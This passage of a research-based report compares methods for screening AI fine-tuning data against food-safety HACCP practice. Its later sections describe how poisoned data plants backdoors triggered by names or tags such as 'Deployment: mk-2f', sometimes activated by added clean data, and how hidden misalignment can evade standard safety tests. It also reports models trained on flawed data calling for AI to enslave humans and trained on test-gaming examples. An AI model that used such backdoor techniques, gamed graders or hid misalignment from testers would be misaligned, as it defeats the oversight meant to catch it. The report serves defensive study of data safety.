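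The gradient is most useful on the "obedient agent" conversations. These figures are averages over five seeds. The content filters' results had a standard deviation of 14 points for OpenAI's tool and 25 for Llama Guard, so it is uncertain which of the two filters is better here. GradShield's results varied by less than one point.

The score relies on a well-behaved original model. When Hu and colleagues computed the score with a model that had already learned from harmful data, the score no longer separated good rows from bad ones. A firm that fine-tunes the same model repeatedly should probably score each new file with a version it trusts.

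GradShield and LARF were also tested on different tasks. GradShield had to find 100 planted rows among ordinary dialogues, and Hu and colleagues treated Alpaca as one of the harmless data sets. LARF had to rank the rows within Alpaca, where the damage comes from examples that nobody planted. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues compared GradShield with LARF or DataShield, so GradShield's 1% doesn't show that it would do better on Alpaca.

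A newer method applies LARF's idea to changes in the weights. Wang and colleagues train one copy of the original model to prefer safe answers and another on harmful ones. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's weights gives a safety direction and a danger direction. For each row, they compute the weight change that one training step would cause and scale it to a fixed magnitude, because rows with short answers otherwise tend to score too high. The row's score is how closely this change follows the danger direction minus how closely it follows the safety direction.

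While developing the method, they followed Qwen3 8B through training on 5,000 Dolly rows. The weights kept moving in the danger direction, but safety fell unevenly. A safety score that started at about 5 fell only to 4 during the first and largest part of the movement, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. The same row might therefore do little harm early in training and a lot later, once other rows have brought the model close to the point where safety drops sharply. GradShield can't capture this difference because it computes its scores on the original model.

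### Screening for character traits

All of these screens check for one kind of harm, the loss of refusals. A model can also become dishonest or flattering while still refusing to explain how to build a bomb. According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, Chen and colleagues proposed a broader screen in 2025 that uses persona vectors, which are directions in the space of a model's representations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. Chen and colleagues found that the shift along such a vector during fine-tuning correlates strongly with how much the model later shows the trait. They therefore suggested measuring how far the training data's representations extend along each vector before fine-tuning, and flagging data sets with unusually high values.

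Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this on wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport, which they sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to absurd. The more wrong the answers were, the higher the data scored on dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and the more models misbehaved after training on it. When the training data was wrong arithmetic answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The screen looks promising so far because it responds to data that content filters let through.

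The harder test used 12 recent facts. For each one, the researchers wrote two training sets that taught the model the same false version. They produced the first set by instructing a model to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false, and the second by describing a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers. For 11 of the 12 facts, the first set led to more misalignment, yet the persona vectors gave the two sets similar scores on every trait. Both scored higher than matching sets with the true fact, especially on hallucination. This suggests that the screen detects falsehood rather than how much harm training on it will cause.

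The screen also covers only traits that someone has chosen in advance. If training on the contractor's summaries would teach the model to leave out complaints about electric shocks, screening with a dishonesty vector might miss the problem, and probably no one would have prepared a vector for that omission.

### Computing cost and access to the target model

LARF runs each row through the model only once (a forward pass), so it needs about a third as much computing as GradShield.

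Li and colleagues timed several screens on Alpaca with Llama 3.1. LARF took half an hour on one processor, and the gradient method of He and colleagues took three hours on four, or 24 times as much processor time. Wu and colleagues timed the screening of about 14,000 Dolly rows for Gemma 2 27B. DataShield took 64 minutes, LARF 133 and the gradient method 503.

| Screen | Evidence | Needs the target model? | Computing needed |
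|---|---|---|---|
| LARF | Representations at one layer | Yes, for best results | One forward pass |
| DataShield | Representations in three other models | No | Three forward passes through models of 7 to 8 billion weights |
| GradShield | Gradients | Yes, including its gradients | About one pass of training |
| Wang and colleagues | Gradients | Yes, though the scores may transfer to other models | Gradients, plus training two reference copies |
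| Persona vectors | Representations, compared with chosen traits | Yes | One forward pass |

DataShield's advantage depends on the size of the target model. Its three models together have about 22 billion weights, somewhat fewer than the 27 billion of the larger Gemma model. For a target with 4 billion weights, the same screening would take more than five times as much computing as one forward pass through the target. A firm that trains several models on one file could still save computing with DataShield, because it would score the file only once.

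Because DataShield doesn't need the target model, a firm could also run it as soon as the contractor's file arrives, before choosing a model. Some independent evidence supports this. The Alpaca rows that He and colleagues picked with Llama-2-7b-Chat also damaged other models more than random rows did. They raised the ASR of Llama 3 8B to 57%, compared with 26% for random rows, and that of Google's Gemma 7B to 49%, compared with 34%.

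The smaller gap for Gemma suggests that some of the risk is particular to each model. DataShield gives a row the same score whichever model the firm trains, so it can't be right for both models when a row harms one but not the other. The arithmetic problems that weakened refusals in only one of the models Cao and colleagues tested are a likely example. A firm that screens with DataShield at receipt would have to rely on a later check with the target model to find such rows.

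## Setting a limit for the screen, checking it and acting on it

A screen can't control anything until the firm decides what score is too high. The picnic list in the earlier example scored 0.11, but that number alone doesn't show whether the firm should train on the list. HACCP requires a critical limit here, with evidence that anything within it is acceptable. Under Codex Alimentarius, a producer that borrows a limit from outside experts should make sure the limit fully applies to its own operation. The published limits for data screens come from experiments on other people's data and models, so a firm should check how the researchers chose a limit before borrowing it.

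### Three ways to choose a cut-off

LARF ranks the rows, and the user then removes a chosen number from the top. Li and colleagues tried this on 10,000 rows each of programming, medical and mathematical tasks. They removed the 2,000 riskiest rows from each set, a number they took from an earlier method. On the programming data, Llama 3's attack success rate (ASR) was 22%, compared with 28% for a random selection. The difference was only half a percentage point on the medical data and less than one point on the mathematical data. The models did their tasks about as well as before. Li and colleagues accept that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety.

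DataShield removes a fixed share of rows, the riskiest 20% by default. That is 2,000 rows from a file of 10,000, and more from a larger file. As with removing a fixed number, whether a row stays depends on the other rows in the file. A chicken plant with a rule like this would throw away the coldest fifth of every batch, whatever its temperature. In *DataShield*, Wu and colleagues report that the riskiest fifth of Alpaca started at a score of 0.0466 and the riskiest fifth of Dolly at 0.0428. A row that scored 0.045 would stay in Alpaca but be removed from Dolly.

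Such a rule removes too few rows from a file with many harmful ones and too many from a file with few. If 300 of 1,000 rows are harmful, removing 200 leaves at least 100 harmful rows, and 100 were enough to undo the model's refusals in the dialogue experiment of Hu and colleagues. When Wu and colleagues removed a random fifth of a set of mathematics problems and trained Phi-3-medium on the rest, its ASR was only 2.7%. Removing the riskiest fifth instead lowered the ASR to 1.2%, which hardly seems worth losing a fifth of the data.

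The firm could try to find a better share by experiment. Wu and colleagues tested several on Phi-3-medium. The ASR was 28.7% when they removed 10% of the rows, 12.3% at 40%, 8.1% at 60% and 5.8% at 80%. Because it kept falling, there is no obvious place to stop, and the comparison doesn't include how useful the models remained.

The scores don't provide a natural limit either. Alpaca's scores average 0.0318, with a standard deviation of 0.0177. In a bell curve with those values, the top fifth would begin at 0.0467, which is almost exactly where it began in the data. So the risky rows don't seem to form a separate group that a threshold could cut off.

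### GradShield's search for a threshold

GradShield sets a new threshold for each file. Hu and colleagues fit one bell curve to the scores, then two overlapping ones. If two curves fit much better, the file probably contains two kinds of row, and the threshold goes at the top of the lower-scoring group. Otherwise, it goes two standard deviations above the average. About 2.3% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so this rule would remove about 23 rows from a clean file of 1,000.

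The provider trains on the whole file first and scores the rows only if the model fails a safety test, so a clean file should never be scored. After scoring, the provider removes the rows above the threshold and retrains from the original model. It lowers the threshold if the new model is still unsafe, or raises it if the model is safe but has become bad at its task. It then trains and tests again, and rejects the job if no model passes both tests within a set number of rounds.

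Hu and colleagues tried the search on files of 1,000 rows that mixed dialogues with openly harmful answers. The original model's ASR was 4%.

| Harmful share of the file | ASR with no filter | ASR after one round | ASR after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | – |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | – |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

One round was enough when harmful rows were a minority. When they made up 90% of the file, the first round did almost nothing, perhaps because the average score was then roughly that of a harmful row and few rows lay two standard deviations above it. The ASR was still 25% after the second round, though a provider could reasonably reject such a file without trying to clean it. The summarising score stayed between 0.50 and 0.54 in every run, so removing rows hardly affected the model's usefulness.

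In HACCP terms, evaluation of the finished model is the critical control point in this design, the pass mark is the critical limit, and filtering the data is the corrective action when a model fails. The design therefore depends on the safety test, which Hu and colleagues assume to be "a gold standard". If the contractor's file contained a backdoor, the model would probably pass the first test, so nobody would score the rows.

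A model can also pass by chance. Suppose the test has 100 harmful requests, as theirs did, and a model passes if it complies with no more than five. A model that complies with 8% of such requests in general would pass about 18% of the time. The loop stops at the first pass, so if the filtering made no difference, three tests would give the provider about a 45% chance of releasing a model that should have failed. A provider could reduce this risk by reserving a larger set of requests for one final test.

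### How many harmful rows get through

Suppose a firm screens 100,000 rows, of which 500 are harmful. The screen catches 95% of the harmful rows and also flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 475 | 1,990 | 2,465 |
| Passed | 25 | 97,510 | 97,535 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The screen wrongly flags only 2% of harmless rows, but harmless rows are so much more common than harmful ones that they make up about four in five of the flagged rows. The firm can probably discard them without much loss, since they are a small part of its data. The 25 harmful rows that remain in the data are a bigger concern.

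Going from 500 harmful rows to 25 is a 20-fold reduction. Under 21 CFR 120.24, US juice processors generally have to reduce the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to be in their juice 100,000-fold. A data screen that good would leave one harmful row in every 200 files like this one. Four 20-fold screens in a row would reach that level only if their misses were unrelated, which is unlikely.

The comparison makes the screen look a little worse than it is. Juice can start with a very large number of bacteria, and the survivors can multiply, while the 25 remaining rows can't. The screen should be judged by how many harmful rows it leaves and whether that many do harm. Nobody appears to have established an acceptable number for fine-tuning, and the available evidence gives reason to worry about 25. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful rows alone undid most of its refusals, and the poisoning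 experiments described earlier suggest that 97,510 clean rows may not dilute the effect of the 25.

The firm could measure this for its own model. It would plant 5, 10, 25 and 50 known harmful rows in data it trusts, train several copies at each level with different random seeds, and find the largest number at which the ASR stays acceptable. If that number were five, a 20-fold screen would be good enough for files with up to 100 harmful rows. For a file with 500, the firm would need a better screen or a cleaner supplier. Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful rows but also flag more harmless ones. If the screen caught 99% of harmful rows and flagged 20% of harmless ones, it would miss only five of the 500 but throw away 19,900 good rows.

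The firm also needs evidence for the 95% figure. If it plants 100 known harmful rows and the screen finds 95, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If the file holds 500 harmful rows, the screen would miss between about 8 and 56 of them. To show that a screen misses fewer than one harmful row in 100,000, the firm would have to plant about 300,000 harmful rows, and the screen would have to catch them all. Juice processors can run the equivalent test because a small sample can hold millions of bacteria and a laboratory can count the survivors.

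### When the model changes

All this evidence applies to one model. In *DataShield*, Wu and colleagues argue that a score computed inside a model partly reflects how that model organises its representations, so it may not hold for another. They had four models score the same data and compared the fifth of rows that each model rated riskiest. On average, two models shared about two thirds of these rows in Alpaca and about 60% in Dolly, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Their rankings of the full datasets were only weakly correlated, averaging 0.08 for Alpaca and 0.22 for Dolly.

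The riskiest Dolly rows also differed by scoring model, with more information-extraction examples under Mistral and more summaries under Gemma 2. The firm that wants a summarising model could therefore lose much more of its good data with one scoring model than with another.

DataShield averages the scores of three models to reduce this problem, but a score that works across models can still need a different limit for each. Wu and colleagues removed the same riskiest fifth of Dolly before training two large models. The ASR was then 9.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 32.7% for Llama-3-70B. Both rates were much lower than after random removal (19.3% and 52.1%), so the score was useful for both models. But a firm that had validated the 20% rule on the Qwen model and then switched to the Llama model would have had an ASR more than three times as high as it expected.

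The firm therefore needs to validate the limit again and rescreen the file whenever it changes the base model, the scoring model or the set of reference examples. Li and colleagues note that LARF's results depend on the quality and make-up of its references. The need for full revalidation is less clear when the learning rate or the number of passes changes, but these changes alter how much harm the remaining rows can do. The firm should at least repeat the experiment with planted rows before relying on the old limit.

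### Checking by someone else

Someone other than the operator should verify that the screen keeps working, as in a food plant. An engineer who has to start a training run by Friday has a reason to judge a borderline file acceptable.

Reading rows that passed is a poor way to find the screen's mistakes. If 25 harmful rows were left among 97,535, a person who read 300 at random would have about a 7% chance of finding one. A much more efficient method is for the checker to add known harmful rows to a file without telling the operator, count how many the screen catches, and make sure all of them are removed before training. The checker can also score a fixed set of old rows every week, much as a food plant calibrates its thermometers. If the scores move, something in the scoring model or its settings has changed.

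The final safety test should use a different judge from the filter. If a firm filters its data with Llama Guard and also uses Llama Guard to grade the finished model, both checks could miss the same kind of harmful answer. Wu and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as their judge, repeated the grading with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Phi-3-medium's ASR after screening Alpaca with DataShield was 17.2% with GPT-4o as judge and 16.2% with Gemini, which makes it less likely that the improvement was a quirk of one judge.

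Planted rows are a good test for the kinds of harm the firm already knows about, but a poor guide to what a determined opponent could do. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that data written to pass a safety screen can pass it and still make a model misaligned. A good record against accidental contamination doesn't protect against such data, just as it doesn't protect against deliberate poisoning of food.

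Monitors that read a model's internal activity while it is in use have limits too. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the AI company Anthropic is putting more work into them because models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, so reading their output may reveal less. Anthropic already uses such monitors, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence. LARF and DataShield use similar signals for a different job, so this assessment doesn't directly apply to them. Still, it would be odd to trust these signals more in a screen that has had much less use.

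### What to do with flagged rows and bad files

The simplest response to a flagged row is to delete it. In the example above, deleting all 2,465 flagged rows would remove only 2% of the firm's harmless data. That is a small loss unless the false alarms are concentrated in one kind of row, which they may be. LARF's riskiest rows were mostly long lists, so a firm that deleted every flagged row might train a model that writes lists badly.

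Masking keeps the row but stops the model from learning the risky parts, which can include what the example was meant to teach. In one Dolly row, the answer is supposed to name an investment firm's partners, and DataShield masked several of the surnames. If it did the same to a two-line summary of a complaint, the model might have little left to learn from. For an openly harmful answer, masking a few pieces seems pointless when the firm doing the fine-tuning can delete the whole row.

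The firm can also quarantine the flagged rows, which means keeping them out of training until somebody has read them. Reading all 2,465 rows at a minute each would take about 41 hours, but the firm doesn't need to read them all to learn whether the file has a problem. Nearly one in five flagged rows is harmful, so reading 20 of them would give a 99% chance of finding at least one harmful row, compared with about 10% for 20 rows from the unscreened file.

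None of these actions deals with a file that is too contaminated for the screen, so the firm needs a second limit, for the whole file, which it can calculate from the earlier experiments. If the model can tolerate five harmful rows and the screen misses one in twenty, the file can contain at most 100 harmful rows. The screen would flag about 95 of those. So if readers confirm many more than 95 harmful rows, the firm should reject the file, even though it could delete every row they found. The example file, with 475 confirmed, is far over this limit. The total number of flags would be a worse limit, because a clean file of this size would also produce about 2,000.

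After rejecting a file, the firm should find out where the harmful rows came from. If they all came from one contractor, the firm should recheck that contractor's earlier files and any models trained on them. Codex Alimentarius recommends this kind of root-cause search, and notes that it can increase the amount of product affected as well as reduce it. The firm should be careful about what it tells the contractor, though. To fix the problem, an honest contractor needs to know which rows failed, but a dishonest one could use the same list to learn what the screen misses.

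A fault in the screen itself calls for a wider response. If the weekly check shows that the scoring model has changed, every file since the last good check is suspect, like the bags of chicken cooked since the last good temperature reading. To find those files, the firm needs a record of each one it screened, with:

- the checksum of the approved file and the source of each row;
- the versions of the scoring model and the reference examples;
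- the limit, the number of rows flagged, and the number that readers confirmed as harmful;
- what the firm did with them, and who made the decision;
- which models it trained on the file.

Someone should review the record before the firm releases the model and compare it with earlier ones from the same supplier. If confirmed harmful rows rise from 10 in 100,000 to 50 and then 90, each file may still be under the limit of 100, but the firm has good reason to call the supplier before the next delivery.

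## Harms that cannot be traced to single examples

The limits in the previous section all count harmful rows, which makes sense only if particular rows carry the harm. HACCP relies on a similar assumption about food. Salmonella is in some pieces of chicken and not in others, and a processing plant can kill it where it is. If melamine gets into a tank of milk, adding clean milk makes each glass less dangerous, though dilution is less reliable against bacteria, which can multiply afterwards. Fine-tuning data can differ from food in both respects. Some files do damage that no small group of rows seems to account for, and in recent experiments clean data made a nearly harmless file harmful.

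### When removing the worst rows hardly helps

When Li and colleagues used LARF to remove the riskiest 2,000 of 10,000 rows of task data, Llama 3 gained little safety outside programming. The table adds their results for two other models. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4, a set of requests chosen to be hard for fine-tuned models, first for the random selection and then for LARF.

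| Model | Programming | Medical questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 28.0% → 22.0% | 29.25% → 28.75% | 18.75% → 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5% → 10.25% | 11.0% → 10.25% | 14.5% → 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.5% → 31.5% | 25.75% → 20.5% | 26.25% → 25.5% |

Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3 had an ASR of 11.25% on the same requests, but that figure isn't directly comparable with those for the fine-tuned models. Llama Guard 3 judged the original model, whereas GPT-4o judged the fine-tuned ones, and only answers that received its worst score counted. The test therefore shows that filtering made almost no difference to the result, but not how much damage the medical data did to Llama 3.

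One possible reason is that every row did a little of the damage. Suppose all 10,000 rows weaken refusals equally. Removing the 2,000 rows ranked worst would then leave about four fifths of the damage, the same as removing 2,000 at random. If 2,000 rows did 90% of the damage, removing exactly those rows would leave only a tenth of it.

The medical answers are very uniform. Fewer than 2 per 1,000 are written as lists, compared with 276 per 1,000 in Alpaca, so they almost never have the feature that distinguishes many of Alpaca's riskiest rows. But uniformity can't be the whole explanation, because LARF lowered Qwen2.5's ASR on the same medical data by about five points. The medical set may also contain a group of bad rows that LARF can't detect in Llama 3.

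The gains are much larger on general instruction data. The June method called *DataShield* (not the method of Wu and colleagues) also removed the top 2,000 of 10,000 rows. Training on all 10,000 Alpaca rows raised Llama 3.1's ASR on DirectHarm4 from 11% to 61.75%. With LARF's worst fifth removed it was 39.5%, and with DataShield's it was 32.5%. For Qwen2.5 the figures were 61.75% without a filter, 34.75% with LARF and 26.75% with DataShield. (The results for Dolly need more care, since several of the figures for Llama 3 reappear exactly under Qwen2.5.)

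Besides using different data, the two tests adapted different numbers of weight matrices. Li and colleagues adapted only two in each layer for their task data, while the June experiments adapted seven, so training could do more damage. Still, it makes sense that a screen does more for a mixed collection like Alpaca, where some rows are much worse than others. Even with Alpaca, the best result for Llama 3.1 was nearly three times the original ASR. *DataShield* attributes the rise in compliance to the cumulative effect of all the training rows, some of which contribute more than others. The results fit that explanation, although the experiments don't test it directly.

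### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, the training examples are plainly flawed, but the resulting harm is much broader than the flaw. In the main experiment, summarised in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, whereas the original model never did. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, for example, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans.

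The researchers also trained models on two other datasets for comparison. Evans, in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the work, reports that secure code produced no misalignment, and that insecure code produced none or hardly any when the user had asked for it and explained why. The same code can therefore be harmful or nearly harmless as training data, depending on the request that comes before it.

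In principle, a reviewer could trace this harm to single rows, because each one contains a real security hole that the user didn't ask for. But the reviewer couldn't see that the damage would spread far beyond code. Automatic filters did worse. OpenAI's classifiers for fine-tuning data didn't recognise the data sets as malicious, according to the *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports on the Nature paper and the researchers' replies.

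A test of refusals could miss the problem too. Evans says that the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, so a provider that trains first and re-examines the data only if the ASR is too high might release such a model. The provider would also need to ask the model ordinary questions and check the answers for hostility and dangerous advice.

The harm a dataset does also depends on the model trained on it. Ed and Anna, who followed up the work, report that Qwen-Coder-32B, a model specialised in programming, gave misaligned answers 6% of the time after training on insecure code, but the standard Qwen chat model of the same size did not become misaligned. Training the chat model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports made it give misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time. A firm that tested the insecure code only on the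 chat model would have wrongly concluded that the data were safe for the coding model.

The severity of a flaw also doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. Ed and Anna found that training on blatantly bad medical advice, such as telling someone to eat a rusty nail, caused much more misalignment than training on advice that wrongly recommended iron supplements. But the *Peer Review File* cites an OpenAI study by Miles Wang and colleagues that found slightly more misalignment from subtle errors than from obvious ones.

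Diluting bad examples with good ones does seem to help. In the OpenAI study, flawed rows had to make up 75% of the coding data, or 25% of the medical data, before misalignment appeared. Evans suggests that when every example shows malicious behaviour, nothing in the data pushes the model to behave well elsewhere, and that good examples would supply that push. If all 300 of the contractor's rows were bad, they would make up 23% of the firm's 1,300-row file, just under the threshold for medical data. But these thresholds come from particular models and data sets, and they differ so much that a general limit would probably be hard to set.

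The size of the effect is also uncertain. One referee objected that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The researchers replied that the newer GPT-4.1 had much higher rates. The referee also pointed out that most firms' data would contain only a small share of unsafe rows, a case the paper had not tested.

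### Traits passed on through unrelated data

With subliminal learning, the rows look harmless. In the original study, by Alex Cloud and colleagues, also published in *Nature* in 2026, a "teacher" model with some trait continues lists of numbers, and a "student" model trains on the results. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) used the same task. One of its teachers was instructed to answer only in German. Asked to extend a sequence, it replied with a list like [753, 918, 426, 179]. The researchers kept only correctly formatted lists and excluded numbers with strong associations, such as 666 and 911. They left the instruction out of the training data, so the student saw no German.

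The trait passed to the student only under certain conditions. Cloud and colleagues found that teacher and student must share the same starting model, so the lists don't seem to hold a message that any model can read. The amount of data matters as well. When Clarke and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 4B only on lists from its German-speaking teacher, 15,000 lists had no effect. With 50,000 lists, the student answered in German up to 26% of the time on average, and with 200,000 it always did. (It did so only when the prompt contained a name, Michael, that also appeared in all the training prompts.)

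These conditions make subliminal learning from the contractor's 300 summaries unlikely. It's a bigger risk for a firm that trains on tens of thousands of answers from another model, especially if both started from the same popular open model.

There is some dispute about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA. Clarke and colleagues found that the German trait also transferred to the student when they trained all the weights, although six of nine such runs later lost it. The training algorithm seems to matter more. The student never answered in German when trained with plain gradient descent instead of the usual algorithm, AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight.

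### How clean data can activate a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning*, published in November 2026, is the most direct challenge to HACCP's assumption about dilution. The title refers to homeopaths' false claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. Some training data did turn out to have a stronger effect when diluted.

Clarke and colleagues instructed a teacher model, a version of Qwen3 8B, to speak German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user who introduced himself as Michael. A student trained on those lists for ten passes never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written, without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. Adding these clean lists activated a backdoor, and the new student answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

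Adding data also makes training longer, so the researchers trained another student on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the mixture had taken. It gave no German answers. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, still with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time. Removing the names from all the prompts eliminated the effect in all nine settings tested, including some where it had been above 90%.

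They also held the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The student gave no German answers when all the lists were clean or all were poisoned. The rate of German answers peaked at 59%, when 30% of the lists were poisoned. In a repeat with new data, the same mixture gave only 37%, so the exact height and position of the peak are uncertain.

Two more experiments show that the effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. One used 600 questions from "Michael" asking for the name of a bird, each answered with a now-obsolete name from John James Audubon's *Birds of America*, such as "Arctic Yager". Earlier work had found that such names can make a model adopt the manner and opinions of the 19th century. The other experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in the corner of each,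 and labelled them all "7". They tested whether the patch would also make the network misread the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which never had the patch in training.

| Poisoned data | Clean data added | Behaviour with the trigger, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 lists from the German-speaking teacher | 100,000 ordinary lists | 0% answers in German | 72% |
| 600 archaic bird names | 20,000 bird names still in use | 8% answers in a 19th-century manner | 72% |
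| 500 patched digits labelled "7" | 9,000 correctly labelled digits 0 to 4 | 10% of other digits read as "7" | 61% |

The bird figures are probably too high. In a related set of runs, a person checked 220 answers that the judge had counted as 19th-century and found a coherent persona in only 56%. The digit result is more reliable because software can count it without a judge. Adding 9,000 more correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead reduced the error rate to 6%, so the kind of clean data matters as well as the amount.

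The most worrying experiment used examples of cheating. In one, the user asks for a definition of "genetic algorithm" and explains that the score will depend on the share of technical keywords, and the answer is a string of keywords. Each example has a system prompt telling the model that its only goal is to pass the grading script. Researchers use such prompts, called inoculation prompts, to keep bad behaviour in the training data from spreading.

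Qwen3 8B trained on 970 of these rows gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the same grading prompt, not far above the untrained model's 4.3%. Clarke and colleagues then replaced four fifths of the rows with the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary system prompt. Although only 194 cheating rows remained, the rate under the grading prompt rose to 15.7%. Under the ordinary prompt it was 4.5%, about the same as before training, so a normal safety test would have missed the problem. The researchers reported each run at its worst point, which slightly inflates the rates.

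### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation that needs only a small calculation. Every poisoned row has two features, the task of continuing a list and the name Michael. The German teacher's influence could belong to either, and the poisoned rows alone can't settle which. Let t be the part of the trait that training ties to the task, and g the part that it ties to the name. In a poisoned row the two should add up to 1. In a clean row the name is missing and so is the trait, so t should be 0. Training then finds the values that minimise

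n_p (1 − t − g)² + n_c t² + a t² + c g²

where n_p is the number of poisoned rows and n_c the number of clean ones. The last two terms are penalties for moving away from the original model. The task takes up most of the row and the name is a single word, so a small change to the model can tie the trait to the task, while tying it to the name takes a larger one. The constant a is therefore much smaller than c. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500. Solving for g gives

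g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

With 5,000 poisoned rows and no clean ones, g is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 0.03. Almost all of the trait goes to the task, where the penalty is lowest. The model then behaves normally in conversation, because a question about the weather may mention Michael but isn't a request for a list of numbers. With 100,000 clean rows, g rises to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 0.76, because the clean rows rule out the task as the explanation and leave only the name.

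The full version multiplies n_c by q, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the clean rows resemble the poisoned ones. Unrelated data have a q of 0 and leave g at 0.03. This agrees with the experiments, where replacing all the clean number lists with Alpaca left the rate of German answers at 0%. The formula also implies that a few poisoned rows have little effect, however many clean rows accompany them. With 100 poisoned rows, g never exceeds 0.06.

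Measurements inside the models fit this account. Clarke and colleagues identified the direction in the models' representations that corresponds to answering in German. In ordinary conversation, a student trained only on poisoned lists shifted slightly along this direction, whether or not the question mentioned Michael. The student trained on the mixture shifted about six times as far when the question mentioned Michael, but hardly at all for other names.

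The formula implies that poisoned rows have no effect on their own, yet Gemma learned the trait from 50,000 of them. It also omits the training algorithm and the batch size, both of which affected the results. Apart from the digit network, the experiments used two small open models, and the researchers built all the poisoned data on purpose. Nobody has yet shown the effect in a large model or in data contaminated by accident.

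### Three effects of adding clean data

In the poisoning study by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, described in the first section, clean data made no difference. Clarke and colleagues report that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. In both studies, the number of poisoned examples is a better guide to the danger than their share of the data. In the German experiment with 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect, while 500 led to German in 18% of answers and 5,000 in 72%.

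The studies differ on whether a firm could detect poison by testing suspicious rows alone. In the earlier work that Clarke and colleagues review, reducing the amount of clean data never weakened the poison, so a test with no clean data would have revealed it, but in their own experiments the same test did not reveal it.

Dilution can still work as it does in milk. In one study of subliminal learning, the trait almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from a teacher without it. Enough clean data can also weaken the homeopathic effect. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, the highest rates of German answers in two runs were 10% and 24%. With 200,000 clean lists, the highest rates were 0% and 2%, and most batches contained no poisoned list.

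Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 1,500 rows of risky financial advice, sometimes with a trigger in the system prompt, and diluted this data with 30,000 ordinary instructions. Whether the dilution removed the harm or only hid it depended on the trigger.

| Training data | Misaligned answers without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Risky advice alone, no trigger | 19% to 25% | – |
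| Risky advice without a trigger, plus clean data | 3% to 6% | – |
| Risky advice with a trigger, plus clean data | 3% to 5% | 49% to 54% |

The untrained model's rate was about 5%, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would find both diluted models as safe as the original. The trigger was a system prompt telling the model to be malicious and evil, which a customer is unlikely to type. But a meaningless tag, "Deployment: mk-2f", worked nearly as well with 6,000 rows of advice. When the tag was present, 39% to 44% of answers were misaligned.

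### Hazards that arise from interactions

Some safety engineers argue that an accident can start without a faulty part. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) for accidents in which every part does what its designers specified. A standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely cause is that the sensors picked up a jolt as the landing legs unfolded, and the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines well above the ground. Inspecting the legs, the sensors and the software separately might have found no defect.

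An STPA team begins with the losses it wants to prevent and maps who or what controls each part of the process. It then looks for ways each control action could cause harm. *From Silos to Systems* applies this method to machine learning.

Suppose the action is approving the contractor's file. Under HACCP, the team looks for a hazard in the file. Under STPA, it also asks how approving a file that passed every test could still lead to harm. The staff might have tested the file alone and then mixed it with similar rows that lacked one of its features, or the firm might have changed the base model after the test. Either possibility would lead the team to approve the file only for a particular mixture and base model.

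HACCP can handle some interactions too. Sodium benzoate and vitamin C are both permitted ingredients in soft drinks, but they can react in the bottle to form benzene, which causes cancer. Testing each ingredient at receipt would miss this hazard. A HACCP team can list the reaction as a hazard and change the recipe, because chemists know which ingredients react. Nobody has a comparable list of interactions for training data, and STPA doesn't provide one. Before November 2026, few teams would have thought to list the possibility that honest answers might activate a backdoor.

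The problem lies more in HACCP's initial hazard analysis, which depends on knowing how harm arises, than in the rest of its procedure. STPA gives the team a better chance of noticing a possibly dangerous combination, but someone still has to test whether it does any harm.

### What is left for checks before training

The assembled mixture is a better place for a main control than each delivery, but screening there isn't enough. LARF, GradShield and both methods called DataShield score each row on its own, so a poisoned number list would get the same score with or without 100,000 clean lists beside it.

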